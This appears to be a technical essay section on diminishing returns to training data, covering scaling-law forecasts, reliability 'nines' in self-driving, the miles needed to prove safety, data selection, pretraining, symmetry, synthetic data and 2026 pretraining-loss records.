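According to the 2020 trend, going from 11.5 to 9.0 percent error should have taken about 30 times as much computing. The 2022 version estimates that 9.0 percent error takes 10^23 arithmetic operations, the same power of ten as the earlier estimate for 11.5 percent. The improvement therefore took much less computing than the trend implied. The size of the difference is uncertain because the estimates are rounded to powers of ten, and both come from fitted curves rather than records of actual computing use.

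The forecast for object detection changed far more. In 2020 the estimated cost of reaching 30 percent error on COCO was $10^15, and two years later it was $1 million. The fitted power had dropped from around 50 to 16, and the best systems had moved closer to the target. When the power is that high, a modest change in the trend's slope can change the forecast a billionfold.

The forecasts also depended on which formula was fitted. Thompson and colleagues fitted a second curve, in which computing grows exponentially with 1/error, much like the c/ln n curve for very heavy tails. It matched the existing results about as well as the power law, but its 2020 forecast for the cost of reaching 5 percent error on ImageNet was $10^19, 100 million times the power-law forecast.

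Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They presented the forecasts to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and some of that improvement soon came. They estimate that three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing. Even after the revision, halving the ImageNet error takes more than 5,000 times as much computing by their preferred measure, the number of operations the networks perform. The finding that error falls slowly as computing increases has therefore proved more reliable than the dollar amounts.

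### Each additional nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. Suppose a system has one nine after training on 10,000 examples, and its failure rate follows a power law with no floor. The table gives the number of examples that further nines require.

| Exponent | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
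|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 0.35 | 7.2 million | 5.2 billion | 3.7 trillion |
| 0.2 | 1 billion | 10^14 | 10^19 |

A single machine can face very different prices for its next nine, as the peg-fitting robot did at different clearances.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, gave a less discouraging description in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work" and that his team achieved perhaps two or three nines in about five years. He meant this as a warning about demonstrations, since a car that works 90 percent of the time has only its first nine and still needs several more, each taking as much work as the first.

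If each nine takes the same amount of work, failures fall exponentially with work, much faster than under any power law. With an exponent of 0.35, gaining two nines takes about 520,000 times as much data, and gaining three takes about 370 million times as much. To do that in five years from data alone, Tesla would have had to multiply its dataset by about 14 every year for two nines, or by about 52 for three. If Karpathy's description is right, either the exponent was much larger or most of the progress came from something other than more of the same data, such as better networks, better labels or a deliberate search for failures.

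Karpathy also spoke of pockets of behavior that need patching. Suppose each patch takes the same effort and removes one kind of failure, starting with the most common. If each kind is a tenth as common as the one before, every nine takes the same amount of work. If there is a long tail, with the frequency of the i-th most common kind proportional to 1/i², each nine takes ten times as many patches as the last. Karpathy gave no measurements and was unsure how many nines his team had gained, so his remark is weak evidence about which case describes driving.

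### Too few failures to learn from

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that dangerous events are hard to learn from because they make up so little of the driving data. In safety-critical perception tasks, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The 2022 version of their paper puts the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. At that rate, recording 1,000 crashes would take about 530 million miles of driving.

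Liu and Feng also derive how much ordinary examples slow down learning. Each training step averages the parameter changes computed from a batch of examples. Suppose only a share p of the examples are safety-critical, and the changes from the ordinary examples average out to zero. If both kinds produce changes of about the same size, the variance of the average is at least 1/p times what it would be if training ignored the ordinary examples. For events that make up a millionth of the data, that factor is a million. Because variance is inversely proportional to batch size, batches would have to be about a million times larger to compensate.

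The assumption of equal size is the weak point. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for early training, when the parameters are still nearly random. A network that already drives well may change little after an ordinary scene, which would reduce the noise. Ambiguous scenes are an exception, for the reason Mobileye gives in its argument about coin-flip labels.

Ignoring ordinary examples also doesn't reduce the miles needed to find the dangerous ones, and those miles increase as the car improves. A car that fails a tenth as often has to drive ten times as far to record the same number of failures. Near misses help because they are more common than crashes, and Liu and Feng argue that training needs them anyway, to give the network examples of drivers who avoided a crash.

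### The cost of proof

Even if a network has learned to avoid nearly all failures, showing that it has done so takes further trials. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. So 3/p trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below p.

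*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied the exact version of this formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

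That is the best case, and if one death occurs during the test, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to measure a fatality rate near the human one to within 20 percent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports their estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers. At that distance, a car that really is 20 percent safer would still fail the test about half the time, because by chance it might have slightly more deaths than expected. More common failures take far fewer miles to test for. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate.

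Each tenfold cut in the error rate takes ten times as many trials to prove, but far more than ten times as much training data to achieve, at the exponents measured for images and driving. For the company's image classifier, measuring an error rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 test pictures, a thousandth of the training set. For fatal crashes, the trials needed for proof can be impractical to collect, even before counting the training data.

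A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, objects that Kalra and Paddock assume complete ignorance about a car's safety. Nobody puts a car on the road without other evidence that it is safe, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to that evidence. Suppose engineers are already 90 percent confident that a car's fatality rate is below the human rate, and their uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution. Their confidence is then equivalent to the evidence from about 210 million miles driven without a death, and another 64 million miles without a death would raise it to 95 percent.

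This makes proof easier to obtain, but only if the original 90 percent was justified. The contributor also accepts that conditions normally change, contrary to the usual assumption. A software update can introduce new failures, and a move to another city can expose existing ones, so earlier miles may count for less.

### When a small gain is worth a lot

Falling returns in accuracy can still be good value if a system has to get many steps right in a row. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this argument for language models. If each step fails with probability ε and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing H steps is (1 − ε)^H. Setting this to one half gives

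H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can complete 69 steps in a row half the time. At 99.9 percent, it can complete 693 steps half the time, although its accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the model never corrects itself. To test how models behave in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one tested, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

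Errors became more frequent as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more errors later. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, so the constant-error formula may suit them better.

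In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5, one of the leading models in 2025, could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If errors were equally likely at every step, this would mean step accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent. A short test would hardly distinguish the two models, although GPT-5 could complete tasks five times as long.

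Data still has diminishing returns despite this compounding. If ε follows a power law with no floor, the length H grows as n^α. When α is 0.35, ten times the data multiplies H by only 2.2. Requiring a higher success rate also shortens the tasks a model can handle. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, a model can complete a 693-step task half the time, but to succeed 99 percent of the time, it is limited to tasks of about 10 steps.

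Whether more data is worth buying therefore depends on how long the useful tasks are. Suppose a job takes 500 steps and is worthless unless all of them are right. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step finishes it 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent at 99.9 percent accuracy and 95 percent at 99.99 percent accuracy. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy takes far more data than going from 90 to 99 percent, but without that improvement the model would almost always fail at this job.

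## Trials of ways to need less data

Besides collecting more data, researchers have tried to reduce errors by getting more from each example, for instance by choosing examples carefully or building known rules into the network. A method that works may lower the learning curve, so that reaching any given error takes a fixed fraction of the data it took before. It may also raise the exponent α, which makes the curve steeper.

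### Lower curves and steeper curves

The table compares two improvements to a network whose reducible error falls as a power law in training data, with an exponent of 0.1. One method reaches any given error with a tenth of the data. The other raises the exponent to 0.2 without changing the error at the current dataset size.

| Learning curve | Data to halve the reducible error | Data to cut it tenfold | Data to cut it a hundredfold |
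|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times | 10^20 times |
| Exponent 0.1, tenfold saving | 100 times | 1 billion times | 10^19 times |
| Exponent 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

With an exponent of 0.1, a method that needs a tenth of the data cuts the reducible error by 21 percent when given the same amount of data, but each further cut still requires multiplying the data by the same factor as before. Doubling the exponent reduces that factor to its square root, so it helps more the further the error has to fall.

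Hestness and colleagues found that most improved network designs lower the error curve without making it steeper. To tell a lower curve from a steeper one, an experimenter has to train with both the old and the new method at several dataset sizes. The curve is only lower if the new method needs the same fraction of the data at every error level, such as a fifth, and it is steeper if that fraction shrinks as the error falls, for example from a fifth to a fiftieth.

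### Choosing the most informative examples

Suppose a program has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labeled "above" or "below". With n random examples, the gap known to contain the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/n, because most new examples fall outside it. If the program can instead get the label of the number in the middle of the gap, every example halves the gap. Twenty chosen examples then locate the threshold about as precisely as a million random ones, and the error falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law.

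In 2022 Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues worked out a similar result for a simple one-layer network trained on a selected subset of the available examples. The subset should contain the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between classes, if the pool is large, and the easiest if it is small. If the ranking by difficulty is nearly perfect, error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, but with an imperfect ranking the decline eventually returns to a power law.

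Selecting examples this way saves training time, and it saves labels if the ranking works without them, but it does not reduce the driving or filming needed to fill the pool. Similarly, someone who has to find the threshold from ready-made random points still needs about a million of them to get any that close to it.

Sorscher and colleagues saw error fall faster than a power law when they trained image networks on selected parts of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of house numbers. But most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly on ImageNet, and their own label-free method could discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. In 2023 Fadhel Ayed and Soufiane Hayou reported that random selection beats most ranking methods when 30 percent or less of the data remains. The methods therefore failed where they would be most needed, because exponential progress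 would require discarding ever larger shares of the data.

Better text has greatly reduced the computing needed for language models to reach a given performance, at least in small networks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, the better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing, and the better recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The newer collections use better filters but also draw on far more of the web, so selection accounts for only part of the 12-fold gain.

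These factors apply to only one budget, so they don't show whether the curve became steeper. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering matters less for large networks, which have room to store low-quality text alongside the good. Strict filtering can even make the network worse, because it may leave so little text that the network has to train on it dozens of times.

### Pretraining on something else

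Pretraining can save a great deal of task-specific data, but the saving shrinks as that data grows. In 2021 Danny Hernandez, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured this by training language models to write Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. They asked how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. When Python was scarce, the answer followed the formula

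extra data = 19,000 × F^0.18 × M^0.38

where F is the number of characters of Python in the training set and M is the number of parameters. For a network of 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, pretraining is worth about 250 million more characters, so it multiplies the data by about 250. With 100 million characters of Python, it multiplies the data by less than 7.

Pretraining therefore lowers the learning curve and makes it shallower. While pretraining supplies most of the effective data, ten times as much Python raises the effective total by only 10^0.18, or about 1.5 times, so an exponent of 0.1 for training from scratch becomes 0.018. Pretraining is still worthwhile for a company with few examples, but the company should not extrapolate from the pretrained network's early progress. A slow curve in a pilot may mean that the network had already learned from pretraining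 most of what it could learn from a small dataset. Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining could slightly hurt small networks once they had plenty of Python.

Robot developers now routinely start from pretrained models to reduce the amount of robot data they need. The model in *Mind to Hand* (2025), by the robotics company Astribot, starts from an existing network with 7 billion parameters that handles pictures and text. Astribot trained it further on about 407 billion tokens, including robot movements, and reports that it outperformed two leading robot models on real tasks. The comparison is between finished systems, so it doesn't show how much pretraining reduced the need for robot data.

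### Networks with built-in symmetry

The best evidence for a steeper curve comes from chemistry. A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. If the group rotates, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this rule from examples, while an equivariant network has it built in.

Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh compared designs for this task in 2025 and found power laws whose exponents depended on the design. Equivariant networks improved faster with data than ordinary ones, and equivariant networks that describe directions in more detail improved faster still. These results are a clear exception to the rule that a better design only lowers the curve.

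Theory partly explains why building a symmetry into a program reduces the data it needs. In 2023 Behrooz Tahmasebi and Stefanie Jegelka proved, for a simpler kind of learning program than a neural network, that a symmetry with finitely many versions multiplies the effective number of examples by the number of versions. A mirror symmetry doubles the effective number. Ten interchangeable atoms can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so ignoring their order could multiply it by 3.6 million. At an exponent of 0.1, that would cut the reducible error by a factor of only 4.5.

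A continuous symmetry such as rotation removes dimensions instead, which raises the exponent. Five atoms have 15 coordinates. Shifting or rotating the whole group accounts for six of them, leaving nine. By the 4/d rule, the minimum exponent rises from 0.27 to 0.44, so halving the error takes about 5 times as much data instead of 13. With 100 atoms, removing six dimensions out of 300 barely changes the exponent. This argument also can't explain the differences among equivariant networks, which all have the same rotational symmetry, so something besides dimension must affect the exponent.

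Computing power can sometimes substitute for built-in symmetry. Johann Brehmer and colleagues reported in 2024 that an ordinary network trained on rotated copies of its examples could match the data efficiency of an equivariant network, which has the symmetry built in, after enough passes over the data. The equivariant network still did better when both used the same amount of computing.

### A logarithmic curve from a theorem

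Symmetry also lets a network trained on small objects handle larger ones, such as predicting the properties of hundred-atom molecules after training on ten-atom ones. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, proved how much data this takes when the order of the parts doesn't matter and the same rule holds at every size. Their guarantee covers all larger sizes at once and does not depend on the size of the training objects.

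They treat the rule as a weighted sum of patterns, from simple averages to complicated interactions among many parts. Take a set whose parts are each described by one number. The number of distinct patterns up to complexity k grows roughly as e^(C√k), with C a constant, however large the set is. With n examples, a program can estimate about n weights, so it reaches a complexity k proportional to (ln n)². If the part of the rule beyond complexity k contributes a squared error of k^(−τ), the remaining error is

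error ∝ (ln n)^(−2τ)

The constant τ plays the role of smoothness. Once n is large enough, the error falls more slowly than any power law, and Tahmasebi and Weber proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate. The error follows a power law only if complicated interactions fade exponentially fast, in which case it can fall almost as fast as 1/n.

With τ = 1 and a million examples to start, halving the error takes about 300 times as much data, and halving it again takes a further factor of about 3,300. The paper's formula for a network that only has to handle sets of ten parts is a power law with an exponent of 1/11, so each halving takes about 2,000 times as much data. The power law requires a smaller increase in data only from the second halving, and for larger sets that would happen much later. The theorem's description of the gap between the two cases as exponential is correct as n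 grows without limit, but is little help in judging which case is harder at realistic dataset sizes.

### Repeating scarce data

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four passes over the same text was almost as good as training on new text, and that further passes soon added little. One reason is overfitting, where the network starts to memorize details of the training text that don't help with new text.

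In 2025 Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues showed that stronger precautions against overfitting allow training data to be reused much more. They gave language models only 200 million tokens but as much computing as they could use. The best setting for weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of each network's mistakes. In the limit of many large networks, combining the two methods required about a fifth as much data as the standard method to perform equally well.

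The fitted curves predict a similar saving in data for larger datasets, so the method lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. At an exponent of 0.1, a fivefold saving is equivalent to cutting the reducible loss by 15 percent. That can be valuable when no more text exists, but it takes many extra training runs.

Recordings from inside the human brain are much scarcer than text, because surgeons implant the electrodes only for medical reasons. In *DIVER-1*, Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 5,310 hours of such recordings from 37 patients, varying the amount of data, the length of training and the size of the network, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They recommend adding new recordings first, training longer second and enlarging the network last. But for driving, the larger NVIDIA network needed 63 percent less data, so the best order depends on whether the size of the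 network or the amount of data limits performance more.

### Synthetic examples

Another way around a shortage is to train on the output of an existing network. The long-tail model shows the risk. A program that has memorized 10,000 examples from a tail with β = 2 fails on 0.69 percent of cases. It can't generate kinds of examples that were missing from its training data, so if a second program trains only on its output, that program's learning curve has a floor at 0.69 percent error, even with unlimited synthetic data. Elvis Dohmatob, Julia Kempe and colleagues analyzed this effect in 2024.

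Mixing in real data keeps the rare kinds available. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models in 2025 to compare mixtures. Training only on web text that another model had rephrased was no better than training only on ordinary web text. But models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. Training only on textbook-style text gave notably worse results on many subjects.

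Synthetic data can also add information that the original examples lacked, if that information comes from an outside source. A physics simulator can compute the correct results of movements nobody has recorded, which is how Ai2 could train robots without real demonstrations. The simulator's accuracy and variety then limit how useful the data is.

### Searching for failures

Driving companies have a strong reason to look for rare failures deliberately. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, an AI agent that Mobileye uses to do this. Meteor examines a failure of the current driving network and proposes a cause in words. In one example, the network seems to miss pedestrians unless their head, torso and legs are all visible. The agent then searches an index of millions of hours of driving with phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and tests the network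 on the results. If the network does much worse on these scenes than on average, the agent accepts the hypothesis and adds the scenes to the training data.

The test for repeatable failures addresses a weakness of boosting, an older method that gives extra weight to every example a program gets wrong. Those examples include mislabeled ones, and a single mislabeled example can spoil the training. Meteor instead looks for the kind of scene with the highest average error over many variations, so an isolated labeling mistake has little influence.

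When the archive contains too few variations of a failure, a second tool generates more. This simulator, Genario, recreates the failure as realistic video and varies the lighting, weather, road and obstacle position, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026).

The long-tail formulas suggest that targeted search could make the curve steeper. If each kind of failure, once found, takes a fixed number of examples to fix, the exponent is β − 1, by the same reasoning that gave the exponent for network size in the quanta model. For a hundredfold cut in error, the table compares targeted search with the two kinds of untargeted learning from Mobileye's earlier argument.

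| Method | Data needed, β = 2 | Data needed, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted examples | 100 times | 10^8 times |
| Untargeted, perfect memory | 10^4 times | 10^10 times |
| Untargeted, noisy gradient descent | 10^8 times | 10^20 times |

This calculation leaves out the driving needed to find each failure, which grows as failures become rarer. Genario cannot replace that driving because it only makes variations of known failures.

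Mobileye doesn't report how much Meteor or Genario reduced the error of a driving network. The Li Auto study of two rare maneuvers is better evidence for targeting. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua again use the exponent of 0.1 for language models, here to argue that cutting loss ten-thousandfold takes 10^40 times as much data. With the corrected exponent, it takes about 10^11 times as much, which is still far too much to collect, so their case for targeting doesn't depend on the larger number.

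### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its language models predict text after pretraining. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the measure was log-perplexity, which is the same as cross-entropy loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this measure as a basis for shared safety limits among AI companies.

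In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of models since GPT-3.5, by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rises by about 2 percent a year, and at the later rate by about 17 percent. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the trend. METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

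Part of the contrast comes from how flat the earlier period was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The post also notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict. Without a correction, this would make the later models look worse than they are and would explain some of the flatness. The test set was also small.

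The record does establish that the flat stretch was not a floor, because models in 2026 reached lower losses. A planner who fitted a curve to these losses in late 2025 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that little reducible loss remained.

It does not establish that the models learned more from each example. On a power law, taking logarithms gives

ln(loss − floor) = ln A − α ln n

The reducible loss on the left side can fall faster because n is growing faster, because better methods are lowering A, or because α has increased. A plot of the record against time combines all three effects with any change in network size. Steady growth in data would not accelerate the decline by itself. If the data grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop gets smaller.

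Without the exponent and floor, the drop also can't be converted into an amount of data. Suppose the reducible loss was 0.5 before falling by 0.156 over a year. That improvement is equivalent to using 42 times as much data if the exponent is 0.1, but only 3.5 times as much if it is 0.3.

The speed since February may have a mundane explanation. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research, along with computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, the speed is partly catching up and may not last. The flat stretch before 2026 fits this explanation, but it would also fit a real and lasting improvement in methods.

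Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR judges that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the earlier years. The two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

It is also unclear how much the faster fall in loss has improved finished models. Techkoll reports that two indexes of overall capability show no matching change in trend. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which would affect the indexes but not the loss.

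Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing used for training. That would separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, but measuring data efficiency would also require knowing how many different tokens each model saw. Even then, one model per method gives only one point on each learning curve. OpenAI would have to train small models with its 2023 and 2026 methods on several amounts of the same text to find out whether the newer methods lowered the curve or made it steeper.
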